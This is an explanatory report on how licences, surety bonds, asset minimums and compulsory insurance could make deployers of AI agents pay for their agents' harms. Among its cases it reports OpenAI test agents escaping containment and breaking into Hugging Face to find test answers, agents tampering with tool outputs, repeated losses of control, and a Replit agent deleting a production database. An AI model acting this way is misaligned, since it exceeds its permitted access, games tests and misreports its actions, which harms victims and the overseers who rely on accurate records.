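# Licences, surety bonds and compulsory insurance for businesses that deploy autonomous AI agents

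## AI agents in commerce and who pays for their failures today

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions such as payments or orders with little or no human approval of each step. The deployer is the business that offers the agent's services to others or uses the agent to act on its own behalf. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when ChatGPT buys something for a subscriber. When an agent's mistake costs somebody money, the deployer is usually the first party expected to pay, but it can be a very small company that may not have the money. Governments could require deployers to show in advance that they, or a guarantor or insurer, can pay. They have long used licences, bonds and compulsory insurance to require this of builders, freight brokers, mortgage lenders and oil drillers, with uneven results.

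### What agents do, and how they go wrong

Consumers can use AI agents to shop. *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a user who asks an agent for a weekend in Miami under $700 at the same hotel as last time, plus a carry-on bag. The agent books the flights and the room and orders the bag. Businesses also use agents to answer customers, quote prices, negotiate with suppliers, pay invoices and place trades. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, cover both a ChatGPT payment wallet and "Business Agents" that companies can configure inside ChatGPT.

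Many of the known failures are small. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives several examples, including a newspaper columnist's agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs and Anthropic's Claude, which people talked into selling stock at a loss while it was running an experimental office shop. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites a more serious case, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database that a user's business ran on. People make mistakes like these too, but Desai and Riedl worry that software, because it works faster, might make them more often and at greater cost.

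The policy problem is harm to people other than the deployer. If an agent sells its deployer's stock at half price, the deployer bears most of the loss, so it has a reason to prevent such mistakes even without a law. The people harmed may be the deployer's customers, who accepted its terms; businesses on the other side of a deal, such as a merchant who fills an agent's order or a supplier who ships goods on credit; or strangers who have no contract with the deployer. Each instrument protects some of these groups better than others. A bond protects whoever the bond or the statute behind it names, often customers, while liability insurance also covers claims by outsiders.

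### The deployer's own customer

The best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), predates modern agents. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia treated this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt received about C$800, including interest and fees.

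The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but California law now includes its central point. Section 1714.46 of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was at fault. A deployer can therefore blame the developer, and the developer can blame the deployer's instructions.

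A deployer can rarely escape liability by blaming its software, but its contract can offer better protection. Under OpenAI's terms, the user is responsible for what an agent does on the user's behalf, including purchases, and must monitor the account and take any errors to the bank or payment provider. OpenAI's consumer contract, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, limits the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service over the past twelve months. Unless consumer law overrides that clause, a user on the free plan whose agent buys the wrong $900 flight could recover at most $100 from OpenAI, and only after establishing a claim. Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund to the user who lost the database, but Hua and colleagues stress that this was goodwill.

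### The card payment, and the business on the other side

A customer who gets nothing from the deployer may still get the money back from a bank. US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transactions, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if they report the problem in time, and many banks and card networks promise to cover the whole loss. As Davis Wright Tremaine explain, the bank that issued the card reimburses the customer. It can then use a chargeback to reclaim the money from the merchant's bank, which reclaims it from the merchant, unless the merchant produces enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment.

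That evidence is hard to get when an agent makes the purchase. Suppose a cardholder gives an agent a card and tells it to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each, and the agent pays $450 each. This is not theft in the ordinary sense, because the cardholder handed over the card and asked for tickets, but the agent had no authority to spend that much. The merchant saw a valid card and an order, but not the instruction. Vaguer instructions make authority harder to establish. "Order my regular groceries" gives the agent some implied discretion, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a substitution fell within it.

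Davis Wright Tremaine expected in late 2025 that merchants without a trusted form of proof would block agents with their existing anti-fraud tools. The firm pointed to Google's Agent Payments Protocol as one remedy, which creates a cryptographically signed record of what the user asked for and another of the purchase itself. These records should settle many disputes about whether an order matched its instruction, but someone still has to absorb the $100 overspend on the two tickets. That may well be a merchant who had no say in choosing the agent.

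Businesses have less protection than consumers when they deal with each other, because the US rules on electronic transfers cover only consumers' accounts. A company that pays a supplier by bank transfer has to rely on contract and agency law. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two pieces of software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. If a company's AI purchasing agent orders ten times the stock the company needs, the company will therefore often have to honour the order, unless the seller knew or should have known it was a mistake.

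Agency law, the body of rules on when one person's acts bind another, fits AI agents less neatly. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that courts had yet to apply it to autonomous AI systems. Desai and Riedl think courts should not apply it directly. They would treat it as a list of harms that engineers must design against, because software does not respond to incentives and penalties as a human agent does. Their point about incentives seems right. A fine or a damages award can change behaviour only if it reaches a person or a company that would rather not pay it.

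A supplier with a valid contract claim against a deployer that has only $10,000 in the bank can recover at most $10,000. Lawyers call such a deployer judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppliers know this and can check a buyer's credit, ask for payment in advance or insist on a guarantee.

### What a deployer can recover from its supplier

A deployer that has paid for its agent's mistake may try to recover the money from the model's supplier, but standard contracts leave little room for this. An early edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the indemnities discussed below. Hua and colleagues report a twelve-month cap, also with exceptions, in OpenAI's May 2025 business terms and Anthropic's June 2025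 commercial terms. ConductAtlas quotes a similar clause from Cohere, another model developer, and an Anthropic clause that excludes consequential losses such as lost profits.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler pays $2,000 a month for access to a model, and its agent sends $400,000 of customers' money to a fraudster. The wholesaler can recover at most $24,000 from the developer, or 6% of the loss. If it signed up only two months before the loss, the cap is about $4,000. The cap depends on the price of the service, which has no particular relation to the damage an agent can do with it. It is lowest for new customers, who presumably have the least practice in supervising agents.

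The indemnities make the arrangement more lopsided. In the same edition of its *Business Terms*, OpenAI promises to cover customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, and customers promise to cover OpenAI against third-party claims arising from their own applications. The twelve-month cap applies to neither promise. A third party injured by a deployer's agent never signed the contract and can sue OpenAI directly, but OpenAI could then recover the money from the deployer, without limit.

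There is a decent argument for making the deployer bear the loss. The deployer decides what the agent may access, how much it may spend and who checks its work, while a developer earning $24,000 a year from an account can hardly price in every use the customer might find. Putting the loss on the party with the most control is ordinary good sense in accident law, but it works only if that party can pay, and the contracts do nothing to ensure that.

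Evidence is a separate obstacle, because the company facing the claim often holds the records of what the agent did. Hua and colleagues add that the agent may have tampered with those records. They cite an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, described next, which found that agents had altered the output of their software tools in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

### A stranger: the attack on Hugging Face

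In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks without the restrictions that normally stop them from doing so. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, software on OpenAI's systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, the incident involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

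For several days, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but does not name an owner. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI learned of the break-in from that post. OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July. A smaller or less capable victim might never have found out whose agent was responsible.

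Instead of seeking damages, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had not agreed. Delangue said on television that the company did not want to go to court. The reason quoted in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) is that a "tiny startup" of about 200 people lacked both the legal resources and the will.

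If Hugging Face had sued, it would have had some basis for a negligence claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises state law as making everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and OpenAI could not have used its agents' autonomy as a defence. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack was foreseeable. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss to someone with no prior relationship to the defendant, and much of the harm that agents do in commerce will be purely financial.

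Others did sue, though neither case is a claim for Hugging Face's losses. On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI and its agents from breaking into computer systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the non-profit sought no damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". California sued on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state claims that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but disclosed 27 such incidents. The California Attorney General's Office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it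 out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). That reply has some basis, since LawAI, a legal research institute, lists Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among those that announced serious containment failures that summer.

California is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could instead count, for instance, the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. The penalties go to public funds. Xinhua describes the restitution request as seeking the return of what a defendant improperly obtained, which may not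 cover the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion.

The attack is an imperfect guide to ordinary commerce, because it came out of a laboratory test and OpenAI is among the AI companies best able to pay a court judgment. Yet even with a rich wrongdoer that had admitted its part, the victim, a stranger to OpenAI, preferred asking for a donation to going to court. A lawsuit would be even less attractive against a three-person deployer with no assets.

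### Four instruments

Legislators have four main tools for changing this. A licence is a government's permission to trade, which it grants on conditions and can take away. A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay a claimant, up to a limit, if the bonded business breaks a stated obligation. The business must then repay the third party. Under liability insurance, an insurer charges a premium and pays what the policyholder owes to others for the kinds of harm the policy covers. A minimum-capital rule requires a business to keep a set amount of its own funds so that claimants have something to collect.

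Lawmakers have begun drafting licence, bond or insurance requirements for businesses that deploy AI agents, while some insurers have been excluding AI from their policies. The requirements are meant to make deployers bear the full expected cost of the harm their agents do, so that they take it into account when deciding how much freedom to give an agent and how closely to watch it. But the requirements might mainly keep out businesses that can't afford them. An airline can easily post a $100,000 bond, while a start-up might be unable to, however careful it is, and its exclusion would benefit larger competitors.

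## Why a business with few assets takes too little care

A judgment-proof deployer has too little reason to prevent harm, because the most it can lose is what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident at the plant could cost other people billions, but the utility would lose at most $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk and spend too little on making it safe.

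### The model

In Shavell's model a business chooses how much to spend on care. Call this spending x, and call the probability of an accident p(x), which falls as x rises. An accident does harm L, and the business has assets A. If the business had to count everybody's costs, it would choose x to minimise x + p(x) × L. But it pays damages only up to its assets, so it minimises

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

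where min(L, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A business with assets of at least L takes the right amount of care. With fewer assets it takes less, and the shortfall grows as A falls.

Suppose a three-person company with $200,000 in assets runs an agent that updates stock records across other firms' systems. Each year the agent has a 2% chance of corrupting the records of a business that has no contract with the company, causing $1,000,000 of harm. Paying someone to check the agent's riskier actions costs $6,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%. Suppose also that the company is liable for any harm its agent does, even if the company took care, and that the victim always sues.

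The check costs $6,000 and lowers expected harm from $20,000 a year to $5,000, which saves society $15,000. But the company's expected damages fall only from $4,000 (2% of $200,000) to $1,000 (0.5% of $200,000). It would spend $6,000 to save $3,000, so it skips the check.

The check saves the company, on average, the fall in the probability of harm times the amount the company has at stake. To find the smallest stake at which the check pays for itself, divide its cost by the fall in probability. Here that is $6,000 / 0.015 = $400,000, well below the $1,000,000 of harm. The figure depends heavily on what the check costs and how well it works. If it cost $12,000, the company would need $800,000 at stake.

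The company also runs the agent too readily. The agent is expected to cause $20,000 of harm a year without the check, but the company expects to pay only $4,000 of that in damages, so it will run the agent for any gain above $4,000. If the agent earns $10,000 a year, the company will run it even though the expected harm to outsiders is twice the earnings.

The company has even less reason to take precautions that limit the size of a loss. Suppose a cap on the number of records the agent can alter would reduce the harm from an accident from $1,000,000 to $300,000. If the chance of an accident is 2% a year, the cap would save outsiders an average of $14,000 a year. The company would lose its whole $200,000 either way, so it gains nothing from the cap. Limits on access and spending are an obvious precaution for an agent, but a company this small has no financial reason to use them unless they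 bring the possible loss below its assets.

The problem is milder if the company is liable only when it was negligent. If courts treat the check as sufficient care, a company that pays for it owes nothing after an accident, so the $6,000 removes the whole expected bill instead of three quarters of it. The check then pays for itself once the company's assets exceed $300,000, since 2% of that is $6,000. But courts would have to know how much care is sufficient, which may be hard with a new technology. Careful companies also don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have too little reason to ask whether the agent is worth running at all.

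Shavell also notes that money spent on care is money that claimants can no longer take, which makes care slightly cheaper for a company that an accident would bankrupt. In the example, this lowers the necessary assets only from $400,000 to $398,000.

### What each requirement changes

The table shows how much the check would save the company each year under different rules, again assuming strict liability. It also assumes that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out, and that the surety charges the same price whether or not the company takes care.

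| Requirement | Yearly saving from the $6,000 check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | No check |
| $25,000 surety bond, no collateral | $3,000 | No check |
| $25,000 of the company's existing cash held as collateral | $3,000 | No check |
| $400,000 of assets | $6,000, if the company can raise another $200,000 | Check just pays for itself, or the company closes |
| Full insurance, priced on observed care | $15,000 | Check |
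| Full insurance at a flat price | $0 | No check |

The bond doesn't give the company more reason to take care, because the company must repay whatever the surety pays out and can't lose more than its assets. After an accident, the surety pays the victim $25,000 and joins the other creditors. The company loses its $200,000, as it would have without the bond, though the victim may collect a little more, up to $225,000 in all.

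Any extra deterrence therefore has to come from the surety's price or from its refusal to issue the bond. The price can do little here. Even a surety that could observe care perfectly, and expected to recover nothing, would expect to lose $500 a year on a careless company and $125 on a careful one. The $375 difference is too small a discount to persuade a company to spend $6,000 on care. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001), a study of US pollution rules, adds that sureties usually charge a simple percentage of the bond limit, a percentage that mainly reflects the risk of bankruptcy. Insurers also pay claims against solvent clients, so their prices depend much more on how risky a client's activity is.

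Refusing to issue a bond is a stronger threat. If the law requires a bond and no surety will issue one without the check, the company must pay for the check or stop running the agent. It will pay if the agent earns more than about $7,100 a year, enough to cover the check, the remaining expected damages and the bond. But a surety that stands to save $375 a year has little reason to inspect the company's software, and a larger bond would give it more. With a $200,000 bond, a surety that could see that the company had run the check could offer a discount of up to $3,000. Together with the $3,000 that the company already saves in damages, this just covers the check. The bond limit and the company's assets then add up to the same $400,000.

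If the company moves $25,000 from its current account into a locked one as collateral, it still has $200,000 at stake. The lock matters if the owners could otherwise take the money out. Boyd describes firms that shelter assets overseas, sell them piecemeal or dissolve before claims arrive. He cites a study by Ringleb and Wiggins suggesting that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small US corporations by 20% between 1967 and 1980. A company whose owners can empty its account has almost nothing at stake. A $25,000 deposit gives it something to lose, but the check would still save it only $375 a year. If the owners instead put in another $200,000 of new money as collateral, the company reaches the $400,000 threshold.

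A minimum-asset rule admits only businesses whose assets reach a set level. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares such rules with compulsory insurance and finds that the best minimum is always below the full harm. A business with assets just short of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so admitting it does almost no damage, and some of the businesses admitted are well worth having. In the example, a company with slightly more than $400,000 pays for the check and expects about $2,000 a year in damages. It therefore runs the agent if its gain exceeds $8,000, although the true cost of running the agent carefully is $11,000. Raising the minimum to $1,000,000 would stop the few companies whose gain lies between those figures, but it would also shut out every other company with less than $1,000,000.

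### Insurance, and whether the insurer can see care

Insurance can work even if the company owns less than $400,000. Suppose the law requires $1,000,000 of cover and the insurer can see whether the company pays for the check. The premium is $20,000 without the check and $5,000 with it, so the company spends $6,000 on the check to save $15,000. It then pays $11,000 a year in total, which equals what the activity costs society, so it will run the agent only if the agent earns more than that. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the company has no more of its own assets at risk, but premiums make it pay for its expected losses in advance and over time. Shavell proves that, if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset minimum.

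The economic case for compulsory insurance is that the company would not buy this policy voluntarily. It expects to pay $4,000 a year if it is uninsured and careless, but $11,000 if it is insured and careful. Four fifths of the premium would cover damages it could never have paid itself. Owners who dislike risk might still want some cover, but in Shavell's earlier paper even they buy none when their assets are low enough.

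If the insurer can't observe care and charges everyone the same, the check no longer lowers the premium. The policy also pays all the damages, so the company has no reason to buy the check. The insurer expects this and charges $20,000. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. The $200,000 company was already careless, so its behaviour gets no worse, and the high premium at least stops it running an agent that earns less than the harm it does. A company with $500,000 would have bought the check if uninsured, because the check saved it $7,500 a year in expected damages, but it stops buying the check once a flat-priced policy covers everything.

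A requirement avoids most of this damage if, as in Shavell's 2005 model, a business need only buy enough cover to fill the gap between its assets and the required amount. The $500,000 company then buys about $500,000 of cover and keeps paying for the check, because an accident would still wipe out its own money. A smaller problem remains, because the premium leaves a company with less to lose. A company with $401,000 would just about pay for the check if uninsured. But the cover it needs costs about $3,000 even at the careful rate, which takes its remaining assets below $400,000, so it drops the check. When premiums are small, this affects only companies close to the threshold.

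Insurers have other tools, such as deductibles, inspections and refusing to pay when a client has broken the policy's terms. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, accepts that the standard tools reduce moral hazard without eliminating it. In the example, one reason is that the company could not pay a large enough deductible, the first part of each loss, which the client must cover. At a flat price, the deductible would have to reach $400,000 to induce the company to make the check, and the company has only $200,000.

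If insurers cannot observe how much care a business takes, either insurance or an asset minimum may work better, depending on the main problem. Insurance does well when care makes little difference and the main problem is businesses whose activity isn't worth the harm it causes. It charges them for that harm and still admits businesses with modest assets. An asset minimum can do better when the main concern is how carefully businesses operate and most of those it admits are worth having, because it doesn't weaken their reasons to take care.

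Logs of an agent's actions should help an insurer see how carefully a deployer runs it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, built a risk score from such logs, based on features such as whether an action can be undone. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the score ranked risk only modestly better than chance (0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A less transparent model trained on the same kind of data reached 0.676. An insurer using either would often misjudge an individual run, though it might learn more from many runs, or from asking whether anyone checks the agent's work.

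Flat pricing also makes some deployers pay for others. In a simulated set of customers, Xu and colleagues found that charging one price per product made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per insured task, while some financial users received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The researchers chose the rules that generated the losses, so the amounts are weak evidence about real markets, but the direction is what one would expect. In their tests, accurate premiums only transferred losses, whereas using the same logs to trigger a review or a block before a dangerous action reduced them. On 1,000 real coding runs, these controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A premium can change behaviour, as it does in Shavell's model, only if the deployer knows beforehand which precautions will lower it.

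Even an insurance policy that doesn't make a company more careful can compensate victims. In the example, full insurance pays the victim $1,000,000, while the company alone could pay only $200,000. Shavell suspects this is the main reason governments require insurance, but he thinks better incentives to take care are a stronger justification. He argues that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people, citing a survey in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

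A licence could require the check directly instead of relying on incentives. This works if the regulator knows which precautions are worthwhile and can verify that the company takes them. Even then, the company would have only $200,000 to lose, so it would expect to pay $1,000 a year in damages on top of the $6,000 check. It would run the agent for any gain above $7,000, although the full cost is $11,000.

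### Objections

Asset minimums keep out businesses that do more good than harm. Suppose the $200,000 company's agent earns $50,000 a year. Even without the check, society gains a net $30,000, but a $400,000 minimum would close the company unless it could raise the money. In Shavell's 1986 example, a chemical plant might cause millions of dollars of damage, but its expected harm is about $100,000. Requiring $2 million of assets would exclude owners who would have been willing to pay the $100,000.

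In the 2005 model, if gains are unrelated to assets, a minimum helps only if the average potential entrant would gain less than the expected harm it does when it takes no care. In the example, that harm is $20,000 a year, so if the average company would gain more than this from its agent, the best minimum is zero.

Compulsory insurance excludes fewer businesses, because a company has to pay only the premium, not find the whole stake. Shavell argues that firms would not be wrongly excluded if they could borrow against future profits. It seems optimistic to assume that a start-up with no revenue could do so, because lenders may doubt that it will ever make a profit.

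The case for intervention is also weaker when the victims are the company's own customers. If customers know the risks, they will pay less for a dangerous service, so the company gains by making it safer. Shavell concludes that financial requirements tend to do more harm than good in such cases. But customers often can't judge how safe an agent is, and Trout reports that, in the theoretical literature, the less customers can see, the further a company's care tends to fall below the right level.

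Another objection is that even rich defendants never pay for many of the harms they cause. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay from "disappearing defendants", whom nobody catches. For several days after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was in effect a disappearing defendant. Victims may also know who harmed them but find it too expensive to prove liability in individual cases. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that this problem is common with AI legal services and leads to systematic under-enforcement.

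Suppose victims identify the company and win in only one case out of four. Even with unlimited assets, the company would save $3,750 a year by paying for the check, which is less than the check costs, so it would skip the check. Insurance has the same weakness, because the insurer bases the premium on the claims it expects to pay, not on all the harm that occurs. In this example, no financial requirement can make the check worthwhile unless victims succeed at least 40% of the time. Courts could in principle multiply damages to make up for the cases they miss, but a company with $200,000 couldn't pay the multiplied damages either.

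A deployer with more than $1,000,000 already faces the full cost of the accident in the example, so compulsory cover adds expense without improving its incentives. Trout notes that firms with considerable assets are judgment-proof only against large catastrophes. Rules can exempt companies that show enough wealth, as many US environmental programmes do, but regulators then have to keep checking that the companies still have it. Boyd points out that auditing corporate finances is not a traditional strength of environmental agencies. Even an established business may not have enough assets. Boyd cites a US government study of 40 medium-sized waste-disposal firms, 37 of which had estimated clean-up and closure obligations larger than their net worth.

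Finally, none of these instruments gives a company a reason to prevent harm for which the law never makes it pay, unless the licence or bond itself imposes the duty. If a contract limits the company's liability to $24,000, as in the wholesaler's case, the check saves it only $360 a year in damages to that customer, however much money it has. Its insurer would cover the same $24,000, so it could offer no larger discount. The contract does not bind strangers, but if a court refuses to award them damages for purely financial loss, the check saves the company nothing on those losses.

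## How a surety bond works

A surety bond has three parties: the bonded business, the surety that guarantees its promise, and the obligee, who is owed the guarantee. In 1989 the developer Talbot Partners hired Cates Construction to build condominiums in Malibu for $3.9 million. Talbot required a performance bond, which guarantees that the builder will carry out the contract. Cates was the bonded business, Talbot the obligee and Transamerica Insurance the surety. The project failed, and the Supreme Court of California's judgment in *Cates Construction, Inc. v. Talbot Partners* (1999) describes what happened at each stage.

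### Issuing the bond

The obligee usually chooses the bond's wording, and the surety can only accept or decline it, according to *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity*, Shahinian and Kantar's chapter in a manual for sureties' claims staff. Transamerica's bond was to be "null and void" if Cates "promptly and faithfully" performed the contract. If Cates defaulted, Transamerica had to remedy the default, finish the building itself, or find another builder and pay the extra cost. The bond's limit was the full contract price. Talbot paid a $27,000 premium for this bond and a payment bond covering workers and suppliers, though more often the bonded business pays.

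Before issuing a bond, a surety normally requires an indemnity agreement, in which the bonded business promises to repay whatever the surety pays or spends on claims. Shahinian and Kantar stress that the company's owners and their spouses should sign too, because owners often put assets in a spouse's name. Without the owners' signatures, limited liability would protect them from a failed company's debts.

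A personal guarantee also gives owners more reason to take care, because it puts their own money at stake. In the earlier example of the company with $200,000 in assets, guaranteeing a $25,000 bond would still not give the owners enough reason to pay for the check on the agent's riskier actions. For that, they would need to guarantee at least $200,000 and own that much outside the company.

According to Clark Hill's *Suretyship* (2026), a law firm's guide for builders, the agreement also gives the surety access to the bonded business's books and a power of attorney, which sureties mostly use to settle claims. If the surety pays a claim by mistake but in good faith, the business must still repay the surety.

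The surety can also demand collateral when a claim arrives, and sometimes earlier. In *Guarantee Co. of N. Am. USA v Xin Dev. Group Intl., Inc* (2025), a case before the Supreme Court, New York County, a surety had guaranteed the restoration of a landmark theatre lobby in Queens. It already held $2 million in collateral and asked for more after a lender began foreclosure proceedings against the developers. Nobody had claimed on the bond, but the court ordered the developers to deposit at least another $3 million. A deployer that signed similar terms could face a demand for cash when it was already running short of money.

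### Making a claim

Licence bonds have a simpler claims process. California requires every licensed builder to file a $25,000 bond or a cashier's check for the same amount, according to the Contractors State License Board's *A Guide to Contractor License Bonds* (2025). A homeowner finds the surety through the board's website and sends it the contract, payment records and messages. The surety investigates and decides whether to pay. Under *Section 7071.11* of the California Business and Professions Code (2024), the builder has at least 15 days to object before the surety settles. If the surety refuses to pay, the homeowner has to sue.

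The surety can use any defence that the bonded business has, such as the customer's failure to pay. It also has its own defences. For example, the surety may no longer have to pay if the obligee changes the bonded obligation without the surety's consent, although many bonds waive this defence. A claimant who misses a deadline in the bond can lose the whole claim. Shahinian and Kantar note that courts generally enforce reasonable deadlines even against claimants who did not know about them.

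On the Malibu project, the developer, Talbot, told the surety, Transamerica, in November 1990 that the builder, Cates, was about to default. Transamerica refused to step in, arguing that Cates and Talbot had a genuine dispute over payment. Transamerica began finishing the work in March 1991, and the bank foreclosed on the project in June. The trial judge found that a proper investigation would have shown that Cates was in default and that Talbot had already overpaid it. He awarded Talbot about $3.1 million against Cates and Transamerica. Cates had gone out of business, so without the bond Talbot would probably have had nobody to collect from.

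About $2.6 million of the award was for losses caused by delay. Although the bond did not mention delay, the Supreme Court of California made Transamerica pay because the bond incorporated a contract in which deadlines were essential. Florida's highest court, by contrast, had read a performance bond as guaranteeing only completion. A bond that lists the losses it covers avoids this dispute.

A jury had also awarded Talbot $28 million in punitive damages for Transamerica's bad faith, which an appeal court cut to $15 million. California's Supreme Court threw out the punitive damages altogether. It held that an obligee, unlike an insurance customer, can recover only contract damages, partly because obligees can negotiate terms that encourage prompt payment, such as interest and legal fees. Colorado's highest court had decided the opposite, reasoning that contract damages do not deter a surety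 from withholding payment in bad faith. The Californian argument is reasonable for a developer with lawyers, but weak for a consumer claiming on a licence bond, who had no part in negotiating it. A law requiring bonds from deployers would therefore have to include terms that encourage prompt payment.

### Repaying the surety

After paying a claim, the surety seeks repayment from the bonded business and anyone else who signed the indemnity agreement. In California, a builder that did not object to the claim has 90 days from the Contractors State License Board's notice to prove that it has repaid the surety, or its licence is suspended. The board's *Bond Suspensions* states that buying a new bond does not lift this suspension.

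The state also blocks renewal of other licences that list the same people until the surety is repaid. This makes it harder for owners to abandon one company and carry on through another. A builder also cannot renew its licence while it owes money on a court judgment larger than the bond. A $25,000 bond can therefore help enforce a much larger debt, though it puts less pressure on owners who plan to leave the trade.

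### How bonds differ from insurance

A liability insurance policy protects the business that buys it, because the insurer defends the business against claims and pays what the business owes. A bond instead protects the obligee, or the customers for whom the obligee acts. The surety has to weigh the claimant's account against the bonded business's and may side with the claimant. The Supreme Court of California cited an earlier ruling that a surety on a car dealer's bond had no duty to protect the dealer.

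Insurers expect losses and set their premiums to cover them. A surety treats a bond more like a loan. It assesses whether the business can keep its promise and repay any claim, and in principle it expects no losses. Licence bonds are a partial exception, because sureties sell them in bulk and expect losses on some of them. The California board's *SB 610 (Glazer) License Bond Study* (2021) put the bonds' loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums collected) at about 20%.

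A surety that pays a claim can demand the full amount back from the bonded business, so a solvent business ultimately pays for its own failures. The surety bears the loss only when neither the business nor its guarantors can repay. An insurer, by contrast, generally cannot recover a covered loss from its policyholder, even if the policyholder was negligent.

This difference also helps explain why bonds can cover deliberate wrongdoing. California's public policy forbids insurance for wilful wrongs, since a business insured against its own fraud would have less to fear from committing it. If a deployer took customers' deposits and deliberately placed no orders, its liability insurer could refuse to pay, but a surety that had guaranteed the orders would have to pay the customers. The surety could then seek repayment from the deployer and its owners. According to the Contractors State License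 Board's *Bond Basics*, people harmed by a builder's wilful and deliberate violations can claim on the builder's licence bond.

Fidelity bonds, despite their name, are closer to insurance than to surety bonds. An employer buys one from an insurer to cover its own losses from employees' dishonesty. The employer's customers are not a party to the bond.

### What the surety checks first

Before issuing a contract bond, a surety reads the contract and considers whether the job suits the builder's abilities. It looks at the builder's past projects, management, finances and reputation, and normally declines if the builder seems unable to do the work or to cover the cost of a default.

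A surety checks much less before issuing a licence bond. The board's study found that sureties relied on a credit rating, and that some would accept a new applicant with only a licence application number. The bond limit was then $15,000, and sureties told the board that they could handle $25,000 without closer checks, but that tripling the limit would almost certainly lead to much stricter ones. The board cautioned consumers not to treat the bond as a sign that a builder is creditworthy or competent.

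A similar licence bond for deployers would reveal little about whether their agents work. At most, it would show that someone with acceptable credit had promised to repay the surety. Before issuing a contract bond, the surety could examine the agent properly, if it knew how, but nobody would pay for that on a $90 purchase. A contract bond might make sense for a company that hires a deployer to manage all its purchasing for a year.

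### A bond for purchasing agents

A licence bond for a business whose agents shop for consumers might contain the following terms. They are hypothetical, though the 15-day and 60-day periods come from California's rules for builders and sureties.

1. The deployer promises that its agent will buy only what the customer has approved in a signed record. The record must state the type of product, the highest price, the permitted sellers and the last date for buying.
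2. If the agent breaches those limits, the deployer will repay the customer or merchant who bears the loss within 30 days of a written demand. The loss is the amount above the approved price or, if the customer did not approve the product or seller, the whole price less any refund.
3. If the deployer does not pay, the surety will, up to a total of $100,000 for all claims. Liability caps in the deployer's own contracts do not reduce what it or the surety owes under this bond.
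4. The obligee is the state's consumer protection agency, acting for the deployer's customers and the merchants that accept its agents' orders. Customers and merchants may claim directly from the surety.
5. A claimant proves a breach with the signed record and the receipt. If only the deployer has the record and it does not produce it within 15 days, the surety will accept the claimant's account of what the customer approved.
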